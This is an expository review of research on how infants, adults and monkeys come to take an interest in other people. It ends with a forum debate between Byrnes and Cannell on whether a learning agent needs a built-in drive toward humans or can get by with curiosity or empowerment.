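None of the biases so far needs curiosity. The best evidence for curiosity in infants comes from babies of seven and eight months, and it mostly leaves people out. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants animated boxes that opened again and again, each with a toy that was sometimes there and sometimes not. An eye tracker recorded the moment at which the infant looked away. To measure how surprising each event was, Kidd and colleagues used an ideal learner that begins by treating all events as equally likely and updates after each one. If event i has happened nᵢ times out of N, and K different events are possible, the surprise at seeing it next is

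−log₂ P(i), where P(i) = (nᵢ + 1)/(N + K).

If the toy has been in the box four times out of four, finding it there again has a probability of 5/6 (0.26 bits of surprise) and finding the box empty has a probability of 1/6 (2.58 bits). Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, a probability of 42 per cent. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 other infants watched toys pop out of three boxes.

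A preference for moderate surprise differs slightly from a preference for learning. A box that contains a toy half the time, at random, keeps producing about one bit of surprise, close to the level infants prefer, even after there is nothing more to learn about it. Francesco Poli and colleagues tried to separate the two preferences in 2020. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and follows up the infants who did it. A simple shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four places. In each sequence, it appeared in one of those places 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, so infants could learn to predict where it would go.

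The researchers measured information gain, as Schmidhuber's 1995 system did, by how far each event moved an ideal learner's probabilities. Each place starts with a probability of 25 per cent. After the shape appears in one place, that place might have 40 per cent and the others 20 each, a gain of 0.08 bits. If the shape keeps appearing there, the eleventh appearance adds less than 0.001 bits. In the original study, information gain predicted how infants looked better than either surprise or predictability did. Infants looked longer when there was more to learn and tended to look away when there was little left. In the combined group that de Boer and colleagues analysed, information gain again predicted looking time and surprise did not, but infants also looked longer at less predictable sequences, so learning was not the only influence. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting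 Irrelevant Evidence* reports that, over many such sequences, infants learned that the first few events carried most of the information and gave the later ones less weight.

Kidd and colleagues deliberately chose neutral, nonsocial toys and shapes because they expected inborn preferences for faces and speech to overwhelm the effect they were looking for. When they needed to bring an infant's eyes back to the screen between trials, they played an animation of a laughing, cooing baby.

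Their account may still help explain why the newborns preferred familiar faces. Kidd and colleagues describe an older idea that infants prefer something familiar while they are still working out its details, and only then turn to something new. A five-day-old has only begun to learn the faces of the adults around it, so those faces could offer more learning progress than a kind of face it has never seen. If so, Damon and colleagues' result would be compatible with learning progress, though they did not measure it.

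Khan and colleagues' video contrasted a person with a machine but did not control how much babies could learn from each, while Poli's task controlled the learning but included no people. An experiment could separate an early bias toward people from the effect of learning progress by showing infants faces and shapes that follow exactly the same schedule. If infants looked longer at the faces from the first event, and kept looking after there was nothing left to learn, general curiosity could not fully explain their interest. If they stopped preferring the faces as soon as the faces became predictable, an early bias would do little more than draw their attention at the start.

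All of these experiments also depend on looking time, and psychologists have long doubted how reliable that measure is and what it means. Because of these doubts, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They found that infants look longer both at things that only look different and at things that differ in meaning, so a long look alone does not show what interested the infant.

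### Partners who answer

Unlike shapes on a screen, people respond to the infant. Watson and Ramey (1972), in *Reactions to response-contingent stimulation in early infancy*, studied how much of people's appeal comes from this. They gave eight-week-olds a mobile that turned whenever the baby pressed its head against a pillow. After some days of using the mobile for ten minutes a day, the babies were smiling and cooing at it. Babies whose mobile turned by itself smiled and cooed much less. Watson suggested that people may become important to infants because people are what usually responds to them. Responsiveness would then be the cause of infants' social interest. An older observation by the psychologist Jean Piaget, which Oudeyer and Smith retell, fits this idea. A four-month-old holding a rattle discovered that moving it made a noise, and kept moving it. Older infants find rattles dull,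 and Oudeyer and Smith think this is because they can predict everything a rattle does.

Testing contingency with a real partner requires a partner who behaves normally but at the wrong times. Murray and Trevarthen (1985), in *Emotional regulation of interactions between two-month-olds and their mothers*, let mothers and babies interact over a video link and then replayed the mother's half to the baby. The babies became distressed or turned away, although the smiles and words were the same. The experiment with the simulated caregiver lacked this control. But the study was tiny and attempts to repeat it have had mixed results, so it is uncertain how early infants notice whether a partner is responding to them.

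Parents respond a great deal to what their infants do. In *Endogenous oscillatory rhythms and interactive contingencies jointly influence infant attention*, researchers recorded infants and caregivers second by second and found that the adults mostly reacted to changes in the infants' attention. When an infant turned to a new object, the caregiver's looks immediately became shorter, then lengthened again if the infant stayed with the object. The robot dog on the play mat needed a partner programmed to respond to it, whereas a human infant usually has a caregiver who adjusts to whatever the infant is already curious about.

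By the end of their first year, infants begin to use such partners to find things out. In *Infant pointing serves an interrogative function* (Begus and Southgate, 2012), an adult named familiar objects for 16-month-olds, either correctly or wrongly. The infants then pointed at new objects more often for the adult who had named them correctly. The adult's competence should not have mattered if the infants pointed only to share their excitement. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn* (Begus, Gliga and Southgate, 2014), infants of the same age pointed at one of two new objects, and an adult demonstrated either that object or the other one. Ten minutes later, the infants were better at copying demonstrations with the object they had chosen, although they had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely.

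Infants can also choose whom to ask. In *"I don't know but I know who to ask"*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise (2020) introduced 30 twelve-month-olds to two equally friendly adults, only one of whom knew the names of things. They then showed the infants two unknown objects and asked them to find one by a name they had never heard. The infants turned to the knowledgeable adult after this request, but not at other points in the session.

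These infants wanted to know about objects and used the adult to find out, which is different from being curious about the adult. But an infant who picks the better informant must have learned what each person knows, which can't be observed directly. General curiosity about the world can therefore give a child a reason to study minds, without any reward for doing so.

A drive to learn may even account for preferences that look purely social, such as infants' tendency to prefer people who speak their own language. Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2016), in *Infants' preferences for native speakers are associated with an expectation of information*, measured a brain rhythm that increases when 11-month-olds are about to be taught something. It increased more when the infants faced a native speaker than when they faced a foreigner. Infants may therefore prefer native speakers because they expect to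 learn more from them. The recordings show that the expectation and the preference go together, but not which causes the other.

How adults respond to these requests seems to matter. De Boer and colleagues cite a study of free play in which pointing that a caregiver answered in words was associated with a larger vocabulary later, while pointing that got no such answer was associated with a smaller one. In their own study, they tested 60 children again at three and a half, and those who had been most sensitive to information gain as infants tended to have higher IQs, mainly because of their verbal scores. The link held only for the most curious third, and the linear analysis the researchers had originally planned found no link. They suggest that more curious infants may get adults to talk to them more, which could explain part of the result.

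### The social motivation theory of autism

If an early bias towards people starts off social learning, a child in whom it is weak should learn less about people. Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012) propose a version of this idea in *The social motivation theory of autism*. They divide social motivation into noticing people, enjoying dealing with them and working to keep up relationships, and propose that all three are reduced from early on in autism. On this account, the child attends less to people, gets less practice at understanding them, and so later has difficulty working out what others think. Earlier theories had mostly treated this difficulty as the cause of any lack of interest in people.

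*Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes an experiment by Di Giorgio and colleagues with newborns who had autism in the family. These newborns lacked the usual preference for face-like patterns and for the movement of living things, and tended to prefer upside-down faces and motion unlike that of living things. A measure based on their looking distinguished them from other newborns fairly well (0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But most babies with an autistic brother or sister are not autistic themselves, so the experiment does not establish a difference between autistic children and others. Neuroscience News' *Born to Connect* reports research at Yale in which stronger connections within a newborn's network for social perception predicted more attention to faces later.

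Jones and Klin (2013), in *Attention to eyes is present but in decline*, found that infants who later received an autism diagnosis looked at people's eyes about as much as other infants did at two months, and then gradually less. If they had lacked the usual bias from birth, they should have looked less from the start. The decline would fit better with a change at about the age when, in Morton and Johnson's theory, learned attention takes over from the newborn's reflex.

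The difference may also lie in something more general than a social drive. In *Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism*, Clements, Zoltowski and colleagues (2018) combined 13 brain-imaging studies and found that autistic people's brains responded unusually to both social rewards and other rewards, such as money.

Critics' more basic objection is that the theory's evidence for a lack of interest is behaviour that may have other causes. In *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, Jaswal and Akhtar (2019) examine four behaviours that researchers often interpret as a lack of interest: making little eye contact, rarely pointing, moving repetitively and repeating other people's words. They find other plausible explanations for each, and they quote autistic people who say that they want company. Some say they avoid eye contact because it is painful or overwhelming, or because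 they can listen better without it. Such testimony cannot establish how common each reason is, but it shows that people who avoid eye contact may still want company. Jaswal and Akhtar add that the mistake can do harm, because people who believe a child is uninterested in them may stop trying to interact, which leaves the child with fewer chances to do so.

Research on ordinary infants gives the critics some support. In *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures*, Viktorsson and Astor (2026) gave 50 ten-month-olds three standard tests. As a group, the infants spent 53 per cent of their looking time on a face shown with three objects, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. They looked more at a singer's eyes than at her mouth, and they tended to follow an adult's gaze to a toy. But an infant's score on one test hardly predicted its score on another (the correlations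 were between −0.20 and 0.04), and no single score was significantly related to how parents rated the child's communication. If a single social drive produced all three habits, infants with more of it should have tended to score higher on each test. The sample was too small to rule out weak links, and a study of 12-month-olds had found a modest one between following gaze and looking at mouths. Still, a low score on one such test is poor evidence that a child takes little interest in people. For example, an autistic adult who looks away to concentrate on what a friend is saying would do badly on the first two tests.

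## Adults and monkeys: what information about others is worth

Looking time is a crude measure of what interests an infant. Researchers can ask adults directly how curious they are about other people, and they can offer thirsty monkeys a choice between more juice and a look at another monkey. The results help show whether interest in others is part of a general drive to learn or separate from it.

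### Questionnaires

Renner's *Curiosity About People* presents a questionnaire for measuring social curiosity, defined as an interest in how other people behave, think and feel. Renner tested a longer version on 312 people aged 16 to 77 and kept the ten statements that worked best. Five measure general social curiosity, such as an interest in getting to know new people. The other five measure covert social curiosity, such as liking to look into lit windows or listen to strangers' conversations on the train.

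General social curiosity correlated at 0.42 to 0.52 with three measures of curiosity about ideas and new experiences, while covert social curiosity correlated with them at only 0.12 to 0.16. Renner estimated the underlying correlation between social curiosity as a whole and other curiosity at 0.58. People who like to learn therefore tend to be interested in people too, but with many exceptions. These exceptions don't rule out a single general drive, because the same drive can lead different learners to different things, as it did in some runs with the robot dogs.

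In Renner's study, people who were more anxious about dealing with others had less general social curiosity but more covert social curiosity. On scales from 5 to 20, the most anxious quarter of participants scored 14.0 for general curiosity and 12.5 for covert curiosity, while the least anxious quarter scored 15.2 and 11.3. A shy person may want to know about others but prefer not to ask them. *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity*, which used the same questionnaire in China, also found that socially anxious people had more covert curiosity, and that lonelier people had less general social curiosity.

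Kashdan, Disabato and colleagues (2020) also separated overt from covert social curiosity when they revised their questionnaire in *The Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale Revised (5DCR)*. Grüning and Lechner (2022), in *Five-dimensional curiosity-scale (5DCR)*, list four statements for each kind, alongside others on such things as the joy of exploring and thrill-seeking. An older scale of "interpersonal curiosity" includes items about daydreams, such as wondering what a stranger in a restaurant does for a living. Renner reports that the psychologists Litman and Pezzo used a shortened version and found that high scorers viewed passing on gossip more favourably.

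All these scales depend on people describing themselves accurately, but people seem to flatter themselves. Hartung and Renner (2013), in *Social Curiosity and Gossip*, surveyed 370 people online. Sixty per cent rated themselves more curious than average, and more than half rated themselves less inclined to gossip than average. The same paper cites observers who found that about two thirds of conversations in a university cafeteria were about absent people, whereas people asked about their own conversations put the share of gossip below 30 per cent. The people asked may have been embarrassed, or they may have defined gossip more narrowly than researchers do.

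The scales also don't clearly separate curiosity about people from enjoyment of their company. Someone who agrees with the statement "I'm interested in people" may simply like being with them. In Renner's study, general social curiosity correlated with extraversion (0.40) almost as strongly as with the other measures of curiosity.

### Ten minutes with a stranger

If social curiosity is a drive to learn, curious people should find out more about those they meet. *Social Curiosity and Interpersonal Perception* (Hartung and Renner, 2011) paired up 182 strangers and let each pair talk for ten minutes. Participants described their own personalities beforehand and their partner's afterwards. The more curious half judged extraversion and openness to new experience more accurately. Their ratings of extraversion had a correlation of 0.45 with their partners' self-descriptions, against 0.24 for the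 less curious half. For openness, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.16. The two halves did equally well on neuroticism, conscientiousness and agreeableness, which are harder to detect in a short conversation.

The researchers also asked participants about 63 details of their partner's voice, appearance and behaviour. The more curious half's ratings of openness varied with 32 of these details, compared with 16 for the less curious half. The more curious participants also relied more on details that were actually related to openness.

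But the curiosity scores in this study came from the partner, after the conversation. A stranger can tell whether someone asks questions and listens, but can hardly know whether that person eavesdrops on trains. So the study shows that people who seem curious learn more about some traits, but it can't show why they behaved that way, since someone who wanted to be liked might have asked the same questions.

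Studies of this sort are uncommon. Way and Taffe (2025), in *Interpersonal Curiosity*, argue that research on child development has focused almost entirely on curiosity about the physical world and neglected children's curiosity about what other people think and feel. The experiment with toys in boxes is an example, since its designers deliberately left people out. Adults have not received much more attention. *Interpersonal curiosity as a tool to foster safe relational spaces* reports a search of six databases that found only 146 papers from 25 years mentioning interpersonal curiosity in adults. The term had no subject heading of its own.

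Way and Taffe report that interpersonal curiosity is associated with wellbeing, engagement at school and a sense of common humanity. This doesn't show that curiosity causes them, since happy and engaged children may simply have more attention to spare for others. They also review evidence that families and schools shape curiosity, so some of the differences that Renner measured in adults may be learned.

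### Why people gossip

Hartung and Renner describe gossip as one way to satisfy social curiosity, less intrusive than questioning the person concerned and more open than eavesdropping. It lets people learn from experiences they haven't had. A tenant who hears that a landlord never returns deposits can avoid losing one. Gossip can also discourage cheating, because cheats know that others will hear about it. Sharing gossip can bring friends closer.

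People may enjoy gossip without being especially keen to learn. In the online survey, people who were more socially curious also tended to gossip more (an underlying correlation of 0.51). People who scored higher on two measures of general curiosity tended to be more socially curious (correlations of 0.28 and 0.30), but they hardly differed from others in how much they gossiped (0.07 and 0.04). The best predictor of whether people called themselves gossips was how much they talked about others for entertainment. Much of what people learn through gossip may therefore be a by-product of having fun.

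Robert Deaner, the psychologist who led the first of the juice experiments with monkeys, suggests in an account by BioEd Online that people's habit of reading about celebrities comes from a tribal past, when the actions of powerful people affected everyone around them. Film stars don't affect their readers in this way, so the interest would be a social drive that has outlived some of its usefulness. But general curiosity could also explain the habit, because new events keep happening to people the readers already know about.

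### Monkeys that paid in juice

Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005), in *Monkeys Pay Per View*, measured the value of social information without relying on self-reports. They tested four male rhesus macaques and limited what the monkeys drank outside the experiment, so the monkeys earned about 80 per cent of their daily fluid during test sessions. In each trial, a monkey could look at either of two yellow squares. One brought fruit juice, and the other brought juice and a brief view of a picture. The pictures showed the faces of monkeys in the same colony, the hindquarters of its females, or a plain grey square.

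The researchers changed the amounts of juice every 30 trials and the kind of picture every 150. They then worked out the amounts at which the monkey would choose the two squares equally often. At that point,

value of picture = juice without picture − juice with picture.

A picture's value is measured in milliseconds of juice, which is the time the juice valve stays open. If a monkey is indifferent between 157 milliseconds of juice alone and 143 milliseconds with a picture, the picture is worth 14 milliseconds. The value is negative if the monkey needs extra juice before it will choose the picture.

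The monkeys gave up juice to see female hindquarters and the faces of high-ranking monkeys, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. The difference was about 10 per cent of the average reward. The preference for high-ranking faces held when the researchers compared only males, and brightness, contrast, size and redness did not explain the monkeys' choices. In *Neural Correlates of Social Target Value in Macaque Parietal Cortex*, Klein, Deaner and Platt (2008) repeated the test with two males and reported exactly how much juice the images were worth to them.

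| Picture | Value in milliseconds of juice (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Female hindquarters | +13.8 ± 2.7 |
| Face of a high-ranking male | +6.5 ± 3.4 |
| Grey square | +1.7 ± 2.2 |
| Face of a low-ranking male | −13.0 ± 4.4 |

The amount of reward the monkeys would give up to see high-ranking faces was not reliably above zero, but it was clearly higher than the amount for low-ranking faces. For scale, Deaner and colleagues' example rewards lasted 130 to 170 milliseconds.

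In the first and larger of Deaner and colleagues' two experiments, neither monkey valued pictures of other monkeys as a whole more than the grey square. Individuals also differ. In *The use of preferred social stimuli as rewards for rhesus macaques*, three of four monkeys looked longer at pictures of monkeys than at scrambled pictures, while the fourth preferred the scrambled ones. *Rhesus Monkeys' Valuation of Vocalizations during a Free-Choice Task* reports that monkeys generally needed extra juice to choose an option that came with a recorded monkey call.

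Pleasure doesn't fully explain the monkeys' choices. In Deaner and colleagues' study, monkeys gave up juice to see the faces of high-ranking monkeys but looked at them no longer than at the faces of low-ranking ones. A direct stare is a threat among macaques, so a monkey may need to check on a powerful male and then look away. The researchers conclude that monkeys value seeing another monkey according to how useful it would be in the wild.

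It is less clear that the monkeys were giving up juice for information. A still photograph cannot show what a rival is doing now, and the researchers used only about 20 pictures of each monkey, all of them familiar. An animal that wanted only learning progress should soon have stopped giving up juice for these pictures, but Deaner and colleagues don't report whether the monkeys gave up less over time. Such an animal also wouldn't normally need extra juice to look at a picture, as the monkeys did with low-ranking faces. The monkeys valued pictures of themselves roughly as much as pictures of others of the same rank, although they presumably had little to learn from seeing themselves. The results fit a social drive that depends on rank and sex better than they fit general curiosity. That drive need not be inborn, because all the monkeys had grown up in groups and could have learned whom to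 watch.

### Juice and faces in the brain

Klein and colleagues also recorded single neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the monkey brain that helps to direct the eyes. They analysed 34 neurons, recorded while the monkeys chose between juice alone and juice with a picture. The neurons fired faster when the monkey was about to look at a more valuable picture and when it expected more juice, and the two effects added together. When only one square appeared, so that the monkey had no choice, the picture's value made little or no difference to the firing.

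These neurons therefore appear to represent how worthwhile it is to look somewhere, whether the monkey looks there to see a rival or to get a drink. Klein and colleagues expect them to respond the same way to any other sight that matters to the animal. By the time a monkey chooses where to look, its brain has apparently put social and other rewards on a single scale. A learner with a separate social drive could likewise add a social reward to its other rewards before it acts.

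*Neuroethology of reward and decision making* describes an experiment that timed how long macaques took to fetch food while a video of other macaques played. Monkeys with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, ignored the video, while those with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, another reward-related region, reacted normally. The anterior cingulate thus seems necessary for a normal response to other monkeys, but it also helps to value things that aren't social, so this is not evidence of a brain system devoted to others.

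Brain imaging studies of curiosity in humans have mostly dealt with curiosity about facts. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* describes a 2014 study in which people in a scanner waited 14 seconds for the answers to trivia questions and saw a neutral face while they waited. They later remembered the face better if they had been curious about the answer. General curiosity may therefore help people learn about others who happen to be present. But these people were curious about the trivia, so the study cannot distinguish curiosity about people from other kinds of curiosity.

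### What people will give up or ask for

Researchers have adapted the juice test for people. According to Scientific American's *What Monkeys Can Teach Us about Advertising*, participants could choose a smaller cash reward in return for a glimpse of a picture. As with the monkeys, the amount they gave up would show how much they wanted to look, but not whether they wanted to learn, because an attractive face can be worth a few cents even to a viewer who has no interest in the person.

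Asking for facts about a person is closer to curiosity. Renner cites an experiment by Swann, Stephenson and Pittman in which participants were due to interview a stranger. Those who had recently been deprived of control asked for more revealing information about the stranger than others did. People may want to know about others partly to feel that they can predict and manage what happens to themselves. This motive lies between general curiosity and a social drive. It gives people a reason to study whoever affects their lives, but it could equally lead them to study other influences, such as the weather.

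### Learning progress in adults

The questionnaires and the juice experiments did not measure how much there was to learn. The main test of learning progress in adults did, but its participants learned about imaginary monsters rather than real people. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 adults an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, only one feature varied, and it determined the food. In the next, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the third, the food depended on both. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

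Players tried each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. Each received one dollar regardless of how well they did. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could choose as they liked.

| Monster family | Share of choices, told to learn | Share of choices, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
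| Two features, one relevant | 19% | 21% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

The players who were trying to learn chose the random family most. They had a reason to, although the choice looks like noise fixation. A high error rate usually means there is more to learn, and they had no way of knowing that this family was an exception. Even so, 88 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the players who were free to choose.

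To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score on every turn,

U = w₁ · PC + w₂ · LP,

and assumed that players were more likely to choose a family with a higher score. PC is the player's success rate over the last 15 guesses in that family, and LP is the change in that rate between the earlier and later guesses. The researchers fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ separately for each player, leaving out 17 who had mastered nothing. They compared models with a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Random choice among four families over 250 turns gives an AIC of 2 × 250 × ln 4, or 693. The model with both terms averaged 492. It fitted better than success rate or progress alone for 71 per cent of the players told to learn and 74 per cent of the others.

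Following progress also seemed to help players avoid the random family. Ten and colleagues compared a group whose choices depended mainly on progress with one that mainly sought a low success rate. The first group spent less of their time on the random family, and 64 per cent of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of the second.

However, the better fit does not mean that most people seek progress, because the fitted weights could be negative. Including LP also improves the fit for players who avoid families on which they are improving. On a standardised scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 among players free to choose and 0.06 among those told to learn, with standard deviations of about 0.64. Some adults seem to pursue learning progress, while others ignore or avoid it.

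LP is also a noisy measure. *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer, 2021) describes it as the difference in success rate between the first five and the last five of the 15 guesses, whether the player got better or worse. In the random family, luck alone would produce an average difference of about 25 percentage points. The paper tried 16 combinations of signals on 159 of the players who were free to choose. The combination that most often fitted best used the success rate, progress in success and progress in uncertainty.

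Other work supports a role for learning progress, alongside novelty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let adults explore environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences. The adults stayed longer where they were learning more, and chose where to go next partly by how much they expected to learn and partly by how new a place looked. Scientific American reports a 2024 study in which more than 100 four-year-olds also used progress and novelty in a touchscreen game.

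Psychologists have not agreed on a formula for learning progress, as *The Curious U* points out, and the choice could greatly affect how much interest a learner takes in other people. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a change in performance should count whether performance improves or worsens. Under their formula, a partner who changed the rhythm of peekaboo would become more interesting immediately, rather than only when the learner began to catch up.

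### The same test with people

The monsters had favourite foods, but a player could sort them by appearance without thinking about what any of them wanted. A test of whether learning progress predicts interest in a person could extend the comparison of faces and shapes proposed for infants. Researchers would first record the choices that several strangers made between pairs of snacks. Some strangers would have simple tastes and others complicated ones, and one would secretly choose by tossing a coin. The researchers would then program machines to make exactly the same sequences of choices. Participants would decide on each turn whether to predict a stranger or a machine, and the model would gain a third term:

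U = w₁ · PC + w₂ · LP + w₃ · S,

where S is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine.

If general curiosity is enough, w₃ should be close to zero, and participants should be as ready to leave a stranger they can predict as a machine they can predict. An attention bias should make them start with the strangers and then divide their time according to progress. A separate reward for learning about people should make the same amount of progress more attractive when it is about a stranger, so w₂ would be larger for people than for machines. If participants never met the strangers, a wish for company or approval could hardly explain the result. Charging a cent or two for each further turn would measure how strong the preference is, as juice did for the monkeys. But as with the twelve adults who watched ball-shaped robots, a preference for people would not show whether the participants were born with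 it.

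## The dispute over a built-in drive to attend to humans

The adults and monkeys in these experiments had lived among others for years, so their preferences can't show what a learner needs at the start. Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell have argued about this question on LessWrong, an online forum. Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies the brain in the hope of making future AI safer, and Cannell writes about neuroscience and AI in his spare time. Both think that most of the brain learns from scratch by a few general methods. They disagree about how many drives evolution had to add, and in particular about whether one of them has to make a child pay attention to people.

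### Rule 110

In the forum's comments, Byrnes proposed that the simplest reward for a powerful learner would combine curiosity with a drive to pay attention to humans and their language. He included the drive because a curious learner can be curious about anything. It could keep improving its models of trees, clouds or the colours of pebbles, or even ignore the world and simulate the cellular automaton Rule 110 forever.

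Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all update at once, each according to its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. The whole rule fits in a table of eight entries, but the patterns it produces are so intricate that they can in principle carry out any computation.

Suppose a learner's predictions improve by 0.10 per hour when it studies the automaton and by 0.08 when it studies a person. A learner with only general curiosity will choose the automaton. Now suppose it also receives a reward of 0.05 for every hour in which it hears a voice.

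| Activity | Learning progress | Voice bonus | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Person | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| The same person, now familiar | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A radio that teaches it nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The learner now chooses the person, and any bonus above 0.02 would have been enough. But it goes back to the automaton once its progress with the person drops below 0.05. If it had nothing left to learn from either the automaton or the person, it would have no preference between the person and the radio, because the bonus rewards hearing a voice, whether or not the learner learns from it.

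A temporary bonus might also be enough. If after 20 hours the learner had picked up enough words to gain 0.12 per hour from the person, it would need the bonus only for those 20 hours. After that, general curiosity would keep it with the person.

Rule 110 distracts some kinds of curious learner less than others. A learner that predicts only the next row stops making progress once it has learned the rule's eight table entries. Schmidhuber's compression reward would also stop soon after the learner found the rule, because the rule and the first row are enough to reproduce every later row. The automaton stays interesting only to a learner that tries to predict many rows ahead without working through each one. Clouds and pebbles may be better examples of distractions, because no short table describes them.

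### Cannell's answer: empowerment

Cannell agreed that pure curiosity has trouble with cases like Rule 110. He argued that the brain also seeks empowerment, which avoids the trouble. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed this measure as a nearly universal alternative to designing a new reward for every task. Let A be a sequence of actions and O what the agent observes some time later. Empowerment is

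E = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A).

H(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the later observation, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The difference is the information the actions carry about the later observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not it uses that influence. If each action has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach.

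An infant watching static on a television has an empowerment of zero over the picture, because nothing it does changes what appears. Running Rule 110 in its head gives it no influence over the outside world either. A parent who responds in four different ways to four different cries gives the infant log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An unreliable parent who comes 89 per cent of the time when the infant cries and 11 per cent when it doesn't gives only half a bit.

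*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that much of an agent's control over the future "flows through other agents". An infant can't open a door or fetch milk, but it can get a parent to do so. Byrnes summarised his disagreement with Cannell in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) and printed Cannell's replies alongside his own text. In one reply, Cannell says that children quickly learn that hidden variables in their parents have a huge effect on their surroundings, and so try to control those variables. The same learning signal applies to the position of a limb and to a belief in someone else's mind. On Cannell's account, people's hidden beliefs are a reason for a curious learner to study people closely, although they had seemed a reason why the learner might give up on people. He explains the desire for social status in the same way, as something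 children learn because status brings influence.

Byrnes replies that infants can't realistically calculate what will empower them. In the comments, he gives the example of putting lock picks in your pocket in the morning, which might be empowering if you spend the afternoon in a city but a nuisance if you spend it on a remote mountain. A baby knows far less about its future than you know about your afternoon. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, though flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes takes this as a sign of more specific drives. Cannell answers that an infant only needs to estimate its influence relative to what it already knows. He says a general learner in a bat's body would discover flapping, and human babies do the equivalent with their short arms.

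Cannell's answer is more convincing for arms than for parents. A baby sees its hand move at once, but a parent's goodwill may not matter until much later. Over short periods, empowerment can favour the wrong things, because it counts different results without weighing their importance. A toy with eight buttons and eight lights offers 3 bits of empowerment, more than the parent with four responses. Cannell points out that a mirror or an echo also scores highly if an agent measures only its influence on what it senses. The adult robot on the play mat, which copied every sound, was an echo of this kind. Cannell suggests measuring influence on the state of the world instead. Over a longer period, a parent would then score much higher than the toy, since choosing which of a thousand things a parent fetches is worth about 10 bits.

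But a newborn has no model of the world that reaches so far ahead. Cannell accepts that an untrained agent can't seek empowerment until it can predict the results of its own actions, and he concludes that it must begin with curiosity. His learner is therefore relying on curiosity when it first attends to people, and Rule 110 can distract a curious learner. His remaining defence is that adults spend so much time talking near a child that any competent learner will form a model of speech.

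### What starts an interest in people

Byrnes and Cannell are arguing about several things at once. The drive that first draws a learner's attention to people doesn't have to be the one that keeps it interested in them, and neither drive necessarily makes it care how they are doing.

They are closer than they seem on how the interest starts. Byrnes doesn't think newborns have an inborn concept of a person. He places the detectors in the brainstem and argues that such a small structure, built from a genome of about 25,000 genes, can only do something crude. The supposed face detector, for example, responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* takes a similar view and extends it to other species. It suggests that inborn signals direct humans to faces and voices, young squirrels to acorns and perhaps beavers to sticks.

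This fits the finding that newborns preferred dark squares arranged like a face, and Cannell doesn't deny that such a detector exists. He says it helps prime the brain and may speed up learning a little, but can't be necessary. He also allows that a designer could give extra weight to modelling people. The experiments with newborns can't settle whether the detector is necessary, because every infant presumably had one. Byrnes himself observes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, so the sight of a face can't be essential. His theory allows for this because it also includes detectors for sound, touch and smell.

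The simulations are a better test of whether built-in detectors are necessary, because their learners had none. The observer rewarded for progress still watched lifelike spheres, and the artificial fish still grouped. This supports Cannell's point about surroundings, but neither the room nor the tank contained anything like Rule 110. The virtual infants could study their own arms instead of their caregiver, and those with the same progress reward rarely got the caregiver to play. Byrnes would expect this result, although the reward's settings may have caused it.

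A direct test would add a screen showing an automaton to the room of spheres. Researchers could adjust the automaton until it offered slightly more progress than the lifelike spheres, then compare observers with and without a brief early bias towards the spheres. If observers without the bias kept watching the screen, while the others still preferred the spheres after the bias ended, Byrnes would be right that curiosity needs directing. If both groups ended up watching the spheres, Cannell would be right that the bias only saves time.

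### What keeps it going

A crude detector can't by itself explain a lasting interest in people. Newborns' tendency to follow faces fades in the second month, so something else must sustain the interest. It could be learning progress, a continuing reward for company, or the discovery that people are useful.

Cannell's case is stronger here. The simulated agents on a circle stayed with each other when they were rewarded for influence, but not for surprise. The influence reward differs from empowerment because it also covered being influenced, but it shows that wanting to affect others can hold a learner's interest. The babies who smiled at a mobile they could control support Cannell only in part, because they suggest that infants who want control will accept a machine. People would keep their advantage only if they kept giving infants more to control than the machine did.

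The monkeys that gave up juice to look at photographs of high-ranking males are harder for him to explain, since a monkey can't influence a photograph. He could reply that they had learned to watch powerful males in real life and that the habit carried over. Byrnes could equally say that the monkeys have an inborn interest in rank, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

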